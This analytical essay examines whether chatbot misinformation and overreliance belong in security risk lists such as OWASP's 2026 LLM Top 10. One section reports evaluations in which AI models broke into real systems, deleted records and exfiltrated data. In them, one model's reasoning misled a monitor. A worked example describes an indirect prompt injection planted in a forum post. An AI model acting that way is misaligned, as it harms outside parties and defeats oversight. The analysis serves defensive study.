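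NIST may make a similar division in its main incident-response guidance. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering a Part A for cybersecurity incidents involving AI and a possible Part B for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. With a Part B, companies would have instructions for handling failures that involve no attacker, and would not have to call them security incidents.

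### One false refund rule in each scheme

Suppose a shop accepts returns within 30 days, but its chatbot tells a customer that the limit is 90. The customer buys a $200 coat, tries to return it after 60 days and gets no refund.

In the first version of the story, someone who dislikes the shop has posted a message on its customer forum, which the chatbot searches. The message tells AI assistants to say the limit is 90 days. In the second version, the model gets the rule wrong without anyone interfering.

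The first version is an indirect prompt injection, because the instruction reaches the model through a document rather than from the user. In ATLAS, its effects would probably count as user harm and reputational harm. Financial harm fits less well, since the attacker took no money and the loss may not count as fraud. The human-AI configuration category in AI 600-1 could apply to either version if the customer trusted the chatbot too readily, though the Air Canada decision suggests that such trust is often reasonable.

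When the customer complains, the shop may not know which version it is dealing with. If the attacker has deleted the forum post, the shop may never find out. It could record misinformation under OWASP's scheme straight away, but it would have to identify the cause before using ATLAS or AI 100-2.

| Scheme | Someone planted the false rule | Nobody attacked the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP LLM list (2026) | Prompt injection, with misinformation as the result | Misinformation |
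| MITRE ATLAS | Prompt injection, then External Harms | No entry |
| MITRE's CWE | CWE-1427 for the injection, CWE-1426 for the unchecked answer | CWE-1426 |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Integrity violation through indirect prompt injection | Out of scope |
| NIST AI 600-1 | Information security, arguably confabulation, and possibly human-AI configuration | Confabulation, and possibly human-AI configuration |
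| US guidance on control incidents (October 2026) | Not a control incident, because an adversary gave the instruction | Probably not a control incident, because the chatbot only gave a wrong answer |
| NIST's planned incident guidance | Part A | Part B, if NIST writes it |

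## What OWASP's 2026 incident count shows

A shop can classify its chatbot's false refund rule correctly without knowing how often such mistakes do harm. OWASP had no figures on this when it began the list. Steve Wilson, who led the 2026 edition with Rock Lambros according to Cyber Security News, told ReversingLabs that the risks were purely theoretical at first. For 2026, OWASP gathered records of 7,714 incidents and found misinformation near the top, although practitioners had voted it near the bottom. This is the strongest evidence for keeping misinformation on the list, because it comes from actual incidents rather than opinions about what might go wrong.

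### How OWASP used the incidents

The records came from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. OWASP built programs called classifiers to sort the records into categories, and found that 6,639 records, or 86%, had enough detail to classify. Wilson told ReversingLabs that the project had never before had enough data to influence its decisions.

OWASP gave the incidents only about 25% of the weight. The rest went to a vote among practitioners, which alone had decided the earlier editions. According to Help Net Security, the project leads justified this by saying that the list is "a consensus product" and that "one noisy year of data" should not overturn practitioners' judgment. They said the 25% weight was enough to move an entry by a tier where the vote and the incidents differed sharply.

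Noise is a good reason for caution, since a month of failures in one popular product could fill a database with similar complaints. Collecting more years of data reduces random noise, but it doesn't correct for a database that consistently picks up some kinds of failure more readily than others. The point about consensus concerns who has the authority to write the list, and would apply even if the data were perfect.

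The table below gives the final order. Its last column comes from a diagram in the 2026 edition, which DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) describes as a target with three rings. Attacks enter at the outer ring, get worse in the middle ring and do their damage at the centre.

| Entry | 2025 rank | 2026 rank | Place in OWASP's diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | Entry point |
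| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | Impact |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | Amplifier |
| Supply chain risks | 3 | 4 | Entry point |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 | Entry point |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 | Impact |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Impact |
| Hidden context exposure (system prompt leakage in 2025) | 7 | 8 | Amplifier |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 | Amplifier |
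| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 | Amplifier |

Misinformation rose two places because of the incidents. Unbounded consumption rose four, which Help Net Security attributes to practitioners worrying more about cost. Opinion therefore moved unbounded consumption further than the incident evidence moved misinformation, as expected from the weights.

### What a 75–25 split can mean

The ranking depends on what OWASP averaged as well as on the weights. ReversingLabs and Help Net Security give the weights but no formula. The simplest method, averaging each entry's rank in the vote with its rank on incidents, almost certainly would not have produced the published list.

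Prompt injection came first in the vote. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone, so its rank there was eleventh or lower. Its average would be at least

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5.

An entry ranked second in both the vote and the incident count would score 2, and one ranked third in both would score 3. Either would beat prompt injection. Sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency seem to be roughly in those positions, since they finished second and third and the vote and the incidents agreed closely on each.

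Prompt injection could still have finished first under this method, but only if every other entry scored more than 3.5. The entry ranked second in the vote would then have to rank ninth or lower on incidents, and the third-ranked entry sixth or lower. Those rankings would be hard to reconcile with the reported agreement.

OWASP may have averaged scores rather than ranks. If the vote counted for 75% of the average, prompt injection with 95 points out of 100 in the vote and 5 on incidents would beat sensitive information disclosure with 70 on each, by 72.5 to 70. A big enough lead in the vote can make up for almost any gap in the incident data. OWASP may instead have sorted the entries into tiers first, which would fit the leads' remark about moving an entry by one.

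Or the leads may have made an exception. Invicti says prompt injection kept first place despite the data mainly because of the strength of companies' defences, which sounds more like a judgment than a calculation. But ReversingLabs reports that the balance between vote and incidents determined every final rank, which would rule out an exception.

The size of the weight also affects the ranking. The next table again averages ranks, which are invented but fit what OWASP has reported. A lower score means a higher place on the list.

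| Weight given to incidents | Prompt injection (1st in vote, 11th on incidents) | Sensitive information disclosure (2nd on both) | Excessive agency (3rd on both) | Misinformation (9th in vote, 1st on incidents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 25% | 3.5 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 50% | 6 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 100% | 11 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

With these ranks, misinformation overtakes prompt injection once incidents get more than about 44% of the weight. The leads' reasons support a small weight, but not specifically 25% over 10% or 45%. A company that spends more on the third-ranked risk than on the seventh because of the list is relying partly on the choice of 25%.

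### The "defense effect"

OWASP attributes the low number of prompt injection incidents to a "defense effect". It argues that teams work hard to stop injection, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database and "the public count understates the risk" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine). Advait Patel, a cloud security engineer who created another OWASP tool, told ReversingLabs that the low count is a sign the defences are working.

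This is plausible. A bank that blocks thousands of injection attempts a month adds nothing to an incident database, even though some attacks would probably soon succeed if it stopped blocking them. But a low count could also have other causes. If the mailbox assistant forwards a message to an attacker, the user may never find out. A company that does find out may fix the problem without telling anyone.

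An incident may also be counted under a different heading. Suppose an attacker uses prompt injection to make a support chatbot reveal a customer list. Newspapers will probably report a data leak, and a classifier that gives each incident one label may well label it sensitive information disclosure. OWASP's diagram shows prompt injection as a way in, and disclosure and misinformation as results. One incident can involve both a way in and a result, so the totals for these categories are hard to compare. Eric's commentary on iThome adds that OWASP drew the amplifiers with dashed lines because they can belong to more than one ring, so excessive agency could overlap with either of its neighbours.

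Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them, and compared prompt injection to death and taxes. His comments make the simplest version of DCOD's explanation, that preventive filters account for the low count, harder to accept, because filters that attackers keep getting past would not keep the count low for long.

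Containment may explain it better. If an injected instruction reaches an assistant that has no way to send email or delete files, the injection succeeds but little happens that anyone would report. In that case, much of the credit belongs to the controls OWASP recommends against excessive agency.

One way to test whether defenses keep the count down would be to compare companies. If they do, companies with weak defenses should suffer many more successful injections than similar companies with strong ones, for the same number of attempts. A public database can't provide this comparison because it contains only successful injections that became known.

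By contrast, OWASP takes the high count for misinformation more or less at face value. There is some justification for this, because underreporting can hide incidents but can't create them. A large number of correctly classified records therefore shows that the failure happens at least that often, though a small number shows much less.

But the list ranks entries against each other, and that comparison is unreliable if people report one kind of failure much more readily than another. Anyone who gets a ridiculous answer from a chatbot can post a screenshot of it, while a successful injection often takes an expert to recognise. Also, if hard work on defenses has lowered the count for injection, neglect has presumably raised the count for misinformation. That is a reason for a company to spend its next thousand dollars on misinformation, since nobody has made the easy improvements yet, but it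 is a weaker reason to think that misinformation is the greater danger.

### What the databases collect

A vulnerability database lists flaws in products, many of which researchers report before anyone exploits them, while a harm database lists cases in which someone was harmed. A chatbot's wrong answer about refunds will rarely get into a vulnerability database, because there is no particular version of a product to patch. It fits easily into a harm database, whether or not there was an attacker.

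OWASP's total for misinformation therefore depends on how many records it took from each kind of source, which neither ReversingLabs nor Help Net Security reports. Suppose misinformation makes up 1% of the vulnerability records and 40% of the harm records, while prompt injection makes up 10% and 2%. The totals for 2,000 records would be:

| Source of the 2,000 records | Misinformation | Prompt injection |
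|---|---|---|
| 1,000 vulnerability records, 1,000 harm records | 410 | 120 |
| 1,800 vulnerability records, 200 harm records | 98 | 184 |

The two entries switch order when only the source of the data changes. OWASP could answer this objection by publishing a separate ranking for each source. The result would be much more convincing if misinformation also came near the top of the vulnerability records.

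Collections of incidents can also be very broad. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* (2026), a public dataset that maps its records to OWASP's categories, contains 7,725 real-world and research incidents, including deepfakes and "AI-enabled harms". Whether or not OWASP drew on this dataset, any such count has to deal with this breadth. If a fraudster imitates an executive's voice to get a payment, the output is false and somebody believes it, but there is an attacker and no company's LLM application has malfunctioned. Classifying the case as misinformation would raise the count, but deployers would learn nothing from it about their own chatbots. A count that includes research incidents might also give a demonstration that hurt nobody as much weight as a real loss.

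Sorting the records also introduces errors. OWASP left out 1,075 records that had too little detail. This may have removed more attacks than mistakes, because a story about a chatbot's wrong answer usually quotes the answer, while a company that has suffered a break-in may say as little as it can. Even a small classifier error rate can also noticeably change the counts. If 600 of the 6,639 incidents were really misinformation and the classifier wrongly added 5% of the others, the misinformation count would rise by about 300.

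Someone has to decide which incidents are misinformation before anyone can count them. If a patient complains that a chatbot gave misleading advice about a disputed treatment, the record may contain little more than the complaint, and how the incident is classified will depend on whether the reviewer accepts the patient's view of the treatment. OWASP's figures include such judgments, so they are not independent evidence that testers would agree on what counts as misinformation.

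### Frequency and cost

A count of incidents also doesn't account for how much each kind of system is used. Suppose a database contains 500 cases of false answers and 50 of agents doing damage. If chatbots gave a billion answers in that time and agents took a million actions, then one in two million answers and one in 20,000 actions led to a recorded incident. An action would be 100 times as likely as an answer to lead to one, even though false answers produced ten times as many incidents.

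This matters more for a single deployer than for an industry-wide top ten, which should arguably reflect the total amount of trouble. A company that runs two agents and no public chatbot learns little about its own risk from the number of chatbots elsewhere.

A count also doesn't distinguish small losses from large ones. The CA$812 that Air Canada had to pay Moffatt and the $77 million lost through the attack on a tax authority's facial recognition system would each be one incident. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a security vendor's commentary, overlooks this when it claims that the incident record shows that "the most expensive failures" were those without an attacker. OWASP's figures show that misinformation was common in the records, but most of those cases may have involved small losses.

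The practitioners' vote may reflect severity better than the incident count does, since people can consider severity when they rank risks. Someone who has spent a month cleaning up after a database theft will probably remember it longer than a dozen wrong answers. They may also give it too much weight, which is one reason to look at incidents as well.

### Agreement on excessive agency

The evidence for excessive agency looks stronger, because practitioners and incidents pointed the same way. In OWASP's release, Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the agent security company Zenity, called it the risk on which expert judgment and the record agree most clearly. (Invicti says much the same, but elsewhere in its commentary calls sensitive information disclosure the one entry with full agreement.)

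NTT Data Intellilink (2026), a Japanese IT company, points out in the second part of *Why Read the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026 Now?* that the entry rose to third without gaining much new content. It concludes that a problem people had foreseen has now appeared in practice. The people who wrote the entry in 2023 deserve credit for anticipating it, because few applications then could do much beyond answering questions.

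The agreement between the vote and the incident record is weaker evidence if the voters had read about the same incidents. A well-known case of an agent deleting a company's data counts once in the database but may influence hundreds of votes. The vote and the record are not independent measurements, although the voters also have experience with their own systems that never reaches a public database.

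It is also hard to tell from an incident report whether an agent had too much power. Suppose an agent whose job is to clear out old backups deletes a recent one. The report will describe the lost backup, but it may not mention what permissions the agent had or whether it could have done its job with fewer. A classifier might put any damage by an agent under excessive agency, even when the agent had only the access its task required. The count is good evidence that agents do damage, but somewhat weaker evidence that unnecessary functions or permissions caused it.

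### Whether frequency makes misinformation a security matter

The incidents show that false output has harmed people in real use often enough that deployers should plan for it. They also make it hard to defend dropping the misinformation entry on the grounds that the danger is imaginary.

Invicti goes further, calling the difference between the vote and the incident record the widest in the list. It argues that security teams haven't caught up with how companies now use LLMs, and considers the rise of two places "probably still conservative". On this view, the voters made a factual mistake, and counting incidents corrected only part of it.

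But the voters may have been judging something other than frequency. Patel told ReversingLabs that the vote measures what practitioners worry about and focus on, whereas the incidents measure what has caused harm. A hospital's security officer might know that its chatbot gives wrong answers every week and still rank misinformation ninth, because the medical staff are responsible for correcting them. The officer has not underestimated how often the errors occur, so incident data would not correct the ranking. If many voters thought this way, the low vote was partly a judgment that misinformation is someone else's responsibility, and OWASP used evidence about frequency to offset a judgment about scope.

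The leads give a better reason for treating it as a security matter, arguing that other software now acts on a model's mistakes. In a passage Invicti quotes, they write that this happens more often than the vote implies, and Patel gives it as the reason for the high count.

A total for the whole category cannot confirm this, because it combines cases that support the argument with cases that don't. Suppose OWASP found 1,000 incidents of misinformation. In 900 of them, a person might have believed a false output, as Moffatt did, while in the other 100 a program acted on the model's mistake. If those numbers were reversed, misinformation would have the same rank, but the leads' argument would be far stronger. To find out which split is closer to the truth, OWASP would have to count from its records how many false outputs led software to act, and how many of those actions exposed, altered or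 blocked access to something they shouldn't have.

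## Whether failures without an attacker belong in a security list

Rich Harang wrote in January 2025 that he considered misinformation "not really strictly a security issue" and thought a list of security risks was the wrong place for it. His objection does not depend on how often models are wrong, so counting incidents could not refute it. He agreed that misinformation "needs to be called out" and that developers should teach their users about it, and he was content with what OWASP had written on the subject. He ended by advising readers to skim the entry.

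Chris Hughes's 2023 remark that overreliance is not necessarily a direct technical vulnerability sounds like the same objection, yet Hughes wanted the entry on the list. They may disagree because they expect different things of a top ten. In Security Boulevard's *OWASP Top 10 for LLMs*, Hughes describes OWASP's lists as guidance on the most prevalent threats and risks in a field. Such a list can include "socio-technical" problems, which come from how people use software. Scott Gerlach, co-founder of the security company StackHawk, gave a more conventional reason for including overreliance in the same article. Research had found that LLM-written code often introduces more vulnerabilities, so a programmer who trusts it too much may release a flaw that an attacker can use.

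OWASP addressed this question in its 2025 entry on misinformation. In one scenario, a company offers a chatbot for medical diagnosis without ensuring it is accurate enough. The chatbot gives patients poor information, they come to harm, and the company loses a lawsuit. OWASP lists this under "Example Attack Scenarios" but calls it a "safety and security breakdown" that required no malicious attacker.

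OWASP includes the case because the company could lose money and its reputation without anyone attacking it. That is a good reason for the company to care about accuracy, but a failure can cause such losses without being a security problem, as when a hospital loses a lawsuit over a wet floor.

### Whether security needs an adversary

The standard definitions don't support defending Harang's view on the grounds that security deals with adversaries and everything else is quality control. One definition in NIST's *threat source* entry lists a malicious person alongside a "natural disaster, technical failure, or human error".

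OWASP's original list, for web applications, has long included security misconfiguration and poor logging, neither of which is an attack. But both matter mainly because of attackers, who may break into a badly configured server or go unnoticed when logs are poor. They are therefore weaker precedents than they seem for listing failures like the medical chatbot's, which harm patients without an attacker.

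A more careful treatment is *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), in which Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues tried to give dependability and security engineers a common vocabulary. Dependability engineers, who try to build systems that people can justifiably trust, had concentrated on accidents and found they also had to consider malice. Security engineers had concentrated on secrecy and found they had to pay more attention to integrity and availability.

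In Avižienis and colleagues' taxonomy, a fault is the cause of an error that may make a system fail, and it can be malicious or not. A vulnerability is an internal fault that lets something outside harm the system, and that outside cause need not be malicious either. They compare an intrusion to a physical disturbance that gets through because the hardware lacks shielding.

But they define security narrowly, as a combination of confidentiality, integrity and availability. They treat reliability (continuing to provide correct service) and safety (avoiding catastrophic consequences for users and the environment) as parts of dependability rather than security.

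On these definitions, the medical chatbot's wrong diagnosis is a "content failure", because the information it delivers is not what the system is supposed to provide. The fault behind it is not malicious, but it may be deliberate. The taxonomy has a class for bad decisions that developers make to save money or keep a system easy to use, and releasing a chatbot without enough testing could be one. The system has failed at reliability and, if the patients were badly hurt, at safety. Nobody has read, changed or blocked access to anything without permission.

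It helps to separate the cause of a failure from the kind of loss:

| | Loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability | Some other harm |
|---|---|---|
| Someone attacks | An intruder copies patient records | A criminal uses a chatbot to write convincing scam letters |
| Nobody attacks | A clerk emails patient records to the wrong address | A chatbot gives a patient a wrong diagnosis |

Most security teams would deal with both cases of exposed records, whatever the clerk intended. Harang's objection is therefore stronger as a claim about the kind of loss than about attackers. Misinformation is an awkward entry because a false answer often does a different kind of harm, and the lack of an attacker matters little.

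Someone who finds even this too narrow could use the broadest definition of a threat in NIST's glossary, but a list based on it could include almost anything that disrupts an organisation's work. The definition covers any circumstance or event that could "adversely impact organizational operations" and doesn't mention unauthorised access, so a wrong diagnosis and a rail strike that keeps staff at home would both qualify.

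In their 2004 taxonomy, Avižienis and colleagues write that a system should be dependable enough to justify how much others depend on it. On this view, overreliance is dependence that exceeds what the system can support, and a company can correct it by improving the system or by letting less depend on it. This is useful, but it makes overreliance a matter of dependability and gives no reason to classify it under security.

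### Breaches depend on policies too

Defenders of the entries can reply that security has always required judgments of this kind, because a policy determines what counts as a breach. When a nurse opens a patient's file, for example, the computer does the same thing whether the nurse is treating the patient or is just curious about a neighbour, but only the second is a breach.

Integrity needs a standard as well. NIST's *integrity* entry refers to guarding against "improper" modification or destruction of information, so someone has to decide what is proper. Avižienis and colleagues accept that failures can be "subjective and disputable". They judge a system by what it is for, which its written specification may describe badly, so a system can follow its specification and still fail. If such judgments are normal in security, it seems unfair to exclude misinformation from a security list because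 it requires a standard of truth.

The reply works against anyone who thinks that proper security categories need no standard. But it does not show that misinformation is a loss of integrity, because the two standards concern different things. Under NIST's definition of *data integrity*, data has integrity if nobody has altered it without authorisation since it was created. An invented drug dose therefore has data integrity if the hospital's system stores it unchanged. A pharmacist who corrected the dose without permission to edit the record would violate data integrity.

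Access rules also differ from facts in that an owner can set them by decision. If a hospital decides that the nurses on a ward may read the files of patients there, that decision authorises the access. Privacy law limits what the hospital can allow, and the rule may be unwise, but a tester can usually apply it without judging its merits. The hospital cannot make a dose safe for children by deciding that it is.

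Some of a chatbot's answers are more like access rules, because they describe something the deployer has the power to decide:

| Question | What settles it | Can the deployer settle it by deciding? |
|---|---|---|
| May this nurse open this file? | The hospital's access policy | Yes, within privacy law |
| Can a customer return a coat after 60 days? | The shop's returns policy | Yes, within consumer law |
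| May the chatbot joke with customers? | The shop's instructions on tone, if it has any | Yes |
| Is this dose safe for a child? | Medical evidence | No |
| Does this summary of a disputed treatment mislead? | The judgment of experts, who may disagree | No |

Appropriateness can therefore be easier to test than truth. A shop can decide that its chatbot shouldn't make jokes, and once it has written this down, a tester can look for jokes. But many companies write down who may open which folder, because the software requires it, and never write down how a chatbot should talk, so the tester has to guess what they would have wanted.

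The contrast is imperfect, because companies also have old shared folders that everyone can open only because nobody ever decided otherwise, and a tester who finds one has to guess what the policy should have been. Still, someone in the company could settle that question the same afternoon, which no one there could do for a disputed treatment.

### Three practical arguments for keeping the entries

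Someone who accepts that misinformation is mostly a reliability problem could still want it on the list for practical reasons. They could argue that wrong output now triggers actions, that the same controls limit both accidents and attacks, and that security staff are often the only people who can stop a release.

Under the claim about actions, some false output falls within the narrow definition of security. Suppose a company uses an agent to close the accounts of employees who have left. The agent misreads an email about an employee's holiday, concludes that the person has resigned and deletes the account. An authorised user can no longer access their files, so the agent's false statement has led to a loss of availability.

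Least privilege, which OWASP recommends under excessive agency, would not have helped here because the agent's job is to delete accounts. The company could have required a person to approve each deletion or had the software check the personnel records first. The second remedy is verification, which OWASP recommends under misinformation, so that entry is useful even for agents that have exactly the permissions they need.

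However, the argument covers only cases where software acts on the output or a person uses it to change a system. A patient who stops taking a medicine after reading a wrong diagnosis has been harmed without any loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. OWASP would have to drop its own medical chatbot scenario if it relied on this argument alone.

Permissions are the clearest example of a control that works against both attacks and mistakes. An agent with a read-only login can't delete the customer database, whether an attacker has misled it or it has misunderstood a request. Mend.io points out in its commentary on the 2026 list that security teams have used least privilege, short-lived credentials, spending limits and human approval of irreversible actions for twenty years, and that all of these apply to AI. It adds that a company can't limit systems it doesn't know it has, and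 that few large companies have a reliable inventory of their AI components. The point is fair, though Mend.io sells tools for making such inventories.

Public bodies also publish advice on overreliance as security guidance. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial Intelligence Overreliance* tells organisations to require human review of high-impact outputs, such as advice to customers and changes to systems, and to prevent automatic action based on AI output. Both measures would help whether an attacker had manipulated the model or the model had made an error on its own.

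A control that works against accidents may still be too weak against attacks. Suppose an automatic check stops 99 of every 100 dangerous commands, and the agent produces ten such commands a year by mistake. One will get through about every ten years, which many companies would accept. An attacker who can try 1,000 different commands in an afternoon would get about ten through. A company that combines accidents and attacks in one test could conclude from its accident record that the check is good enough for both.

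Shared controls also help more with excessive agency than with misinformation. None of the measures on Mend.io's list would make the medical chatbot more accurate. The company would instead need better sources, tests written by doctors, and perhaps a different model.

The claim about power concerns companies where every product needs a security review before release. The reviewer can hold up a chatbot that leaks data. If nobody can hold up a chatbot that gives dangerous advice, putting that failure on the security list gives the reviewer a reason to do so. This fits what Steve Wilson learned from OWASP's survey, which was that companies were asking security teams to help with safety and bias.

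This is probably the weakest of the three claims, because it depends so much on the company. A hospital may have clinical safety staff, and a bank may have a team that checks the models it uses for lending. Where such people exist, giving them the power to stop a release would make more sense than asking the security team to judge diagnoses. The claim also explains only why it is convenient to call misinformation a security problem, and it would apply equally well to a very rude chatbot.

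### Dilution and missing expertise

Critics can answer that a security list becomes less useful as it covers other kinds of problem. Suppose a security team receives 200 reports of wrong answers and five of exposed data in a week, and needs ten minutes to read each one. Reading the reports of wrong answers takes more than 33 hours, which is most of one person's working week. If the team reads reports in the order they arrive, a report of an exposed customer database may wait for days behind reports of incorrect opening times.

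Harang's criticism of another entry in OWASP's 2025 list, on data and model poisoning, gives a real example of a similar problem. The entry recommended retrieving documents to reduce hallucinations, and he couldn't see how this related to poisoning. It also left out what he considered the most important protection, controlling who can change the training data.

The misinformation entry is not to blame for this, though. Most of Harang's complaints concern entries that everyone agrees are about security, and dropping misinformation from OWASP's list would not have fixed those. He thought the sensitive information entry mixed up several different threats and the supply chain entry was too broad, but he found the misinformation text fine.

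The argument about the queue is better, but a company can deal with that problem by sending reports of wrong answers to a different team, whether or not misinformation is on OWASP's list. The list is harder to protect from dilution because it has only ten places.

A more serious objection is that security people lack the expertise to judge these failures. Chris Romeo, who runs an investment firm for security start-ups, told Security Boulevard in 2023 that security people had no substantial training on AI and were all trying to work it out at the same time. Many have learned a good deal since then, but knowing how language models work would not help a security reviewer tell whether a chatbot has mistaken a heart attack for indigestion. Mend.io describes practitioners as "calibrated to attacker-driven risk", which is appropriate because their job is to stop attackers.

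Defenders can reasonably reply that the reviewer doesn't need to know the right diagnosis. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends that a qualified person or trusted source check any answer that affects safety, money, legal position or security. A reviewer could ask which doctors tested the chatbot, on how many cases, and what happened when they disagreed with it. If nobody had tested it, the reviewer could block the release without any medical knowledge.

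This arrangement makes the security team responsible for confirming that someone has checked the answers, and leaves the checking to people who understand the subject. It is sensible, but it works only if the company can find such people and gives them enough time. A reviewer who can't judge the answers may also struggle to notice that a doctor approved 500 of them in an hour.

### Break-ins by Anthropic's models

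Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. These incidents help test whether unauthorised access needs a human attacker. Each exercise was a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden information. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic added a fourth case and a longer analysis in September.

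| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Repeatedly concluded that it was in a simulation |
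| An internal research model | Broke into one company's application after scanning about 9,000 targets | Stopped once it concluded that the system was real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet analysed this case in the same depth |

No person intended any of these break-ins, but the companies affected would readily recognise them as security breaches. One company lost some of its records, and user data left its systems. When Anthropic published its July account, it had reached two of the three organisations then involved, and neither had noticed anything. If they had found the traces first, they would presumably have investigated them as an ordinary intrusion.

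Someone who thinks security requires an adversary could say that the model was the adversary. This is not unreasonable, since Anthropic had instructed each model to attack something and considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. But "adversary" would then no longer imply malice, because Avižienis and colleagues define a malicious fault as one whose objective is to cause harm, and the models' objective was to find the hidden information. The word would mean anything that deliberately enters a system without permission, which would still exclude the medical chatbot.

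The incidents also illustrate that whether an action counts as a breach depends on whose policy is applied. None of the prompts stated which systems were in scope, so the models broke no explicit limit on where they could look, but the companies that owned the systems had not given anyone permission to enter. The missing instruction also affected the models' behaviour. When Anthropic reran parts of the Opus 4.7 incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

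At first, the incidents looked as if a false belief had led to harmful action. In July, Anthropic judged them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for simulations. That would also have made them good examples for the misinformation entry, since correcting the belief would have been the remedy.

By September, Anthropic thought its claims about what the models believed had been too strong. It now found that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence selectively, in ways that justified carrying on. In the most telling experiment, researchers restarted Mythos 5 partway through the incident, after editing the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly behaved as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.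 Checking the model's claim that it was in a simulation would therefore have helped only if the check could also block the next action.

Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. This supports the argument about shared controls, because the same isolation would also have contained a model that a criminal had hijacked.

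Anthropic's tests of its monitors provide a better example of misinformation as a security problem. It checked whether new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event would have caught the incidents. They would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that the environment was simulated and that no real harm was occurring. The model's false output led another program to the wrong conclusion, which is misinformation in OWASP's sense, and it defeated a security control with no attacker involved. (Anthropic's separate live monitors, which can block actions as they happen, caught this behaviour reliably.)

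### What Google pays researchers to report

Companies that pay outside researchers to report flaws must decide which failures count as security problems, and a mistake costs them money. Google's (2023) criteria for its AI products excluded harmful uses already possible with other tools, such as getting an answer to a harmful question when the answer is already online. Google also excluded output that appeared to reproduce copyrighted material, because it had a separate channel for reporting that.

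Google later created a reward programme specifically for AI. By then, researchers had earned more than $430,000 for reporting vulnerabilities in its AI products, according to SecurityWeek. The programme put rewards for security and abuse problems in a single table but excluded jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues. Google still encouraged people to report these, but did not think a reward programme was the right way to handle content problems. SecurityWeek describes all three exclusions as content-related, so Google may well treat an injection that steals another user's email differently.

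Google excludes jailbreaks even though they have an obvious adversary, a user who deliberately gets around the model's restrictions. The presence of an attacker therefore can't be its only criterion. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives as one reason that a jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, which makes the harm hard to assess. For example, if someone persuades a chatbot to insult them, it is difficult to say who the victim is.

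Google's rules are some evidence for Harang's side, since a company with a lot of security experience handles content separately. But a reward programme, unlike a list of risks, pays for each report. If a chatbot gave ten million answers a day and 0.1% of them were wrong, a company that paid $100 for each wrong answer could owe a million dollars a day for faults that anyone could find by asking enough questions. It would have good reason to exclude wrong answers even if it considered every one a security problem.

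The separate channel for copyright complaints may be a better model for misinformation than the exclusion itself. It keeps these complaints out of the security team's queue while giving people somewhere to send them. A company with a medical chatbot could set up a similar channel for wrong diagnoses, provided that a doctor reads the reports and has the authority to switch the chatbot off.

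## How a list entry becomes a compliance test

To catch wrong answers before release, a company has to turn OWASP's description of misinformation into a test that a chatbot can pass or fail. OWASP's 2025 entry includes a definition, eight controls and two scenarios, but no test questions, reference answers or error rate above which a system fails.

Consider again the shop that accepts returns within 30 days and whose chatbot told a customer the limit was 90. Before anyone can say that the chatbot fails a test for misinformation, several people have to add something to OWASP's entry:

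| Step | What it adds | Who supplies the standard | In the shop's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP's entry | A definition | OWASP's contributors, in general terms | Answers should not be false or misleading |
| Mapping | Links to controls in other frameworks | Whoever writes the mapping | Someone links the entry to a control on checking output |
| Testing tool | Prompts and a grader, which judges the answers | The tool's developers, unless the user replaces their tests | A question about returns, with 30 days as the right answer |
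| Threshold | A pass mark | The deployer, or a customer in a contract | At most 5% of answers may be false |
| Request for evidence | A reason to care about the result | A buyer or auditor | No pass, no contract |

### The mapping appendix

OWASP's 2025 edition listed related frameworks under each entry. The 2026 edition puts the links to all nine frameworks in one appendix. Invicti explains that OWASP cites a fixed version of each framework, so the references stay correct when a framework changes.

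Three of the nine come from MITRE (ATLAS, ATT&CK and the CWE) and two from NIST (AI 600-1 and the AI Risk Management Framework). Three more are OWASP's own: the agentic list, a list of data security risks and the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). The last is the AI Controls Matrix from the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry association.

A bank that already requires staff to check letters to customers for accuracy could use such links to extend that control to its chatbot, which is easier than starting a new programme.

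The Controls Matrix probably matters most to a compliance officer, because it lists things a company can do and then show to an auditor. State of AI's *OWASP, NIST, and CSA on AI Coding Tool Security* reports that the matrix has 243 control objectives in 18 domains, with mappings to the EU AI Act, NIST's framework and ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. An officer could therefore go from OWASP's misinformation entry to a CSA control, then to a clause of ISO 42001.

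These links can make a risk seem covered when it isn't. Suppose someone links misinformation to a control that requires the shop to review its chatbot's output. The shop could satisfy the control by having an employee read 20 conversations a week, and then record misinformation as covered. If the employee doesn't know the returns policy, the chatbot could keep telling customers they have 90 days to return a purchase.

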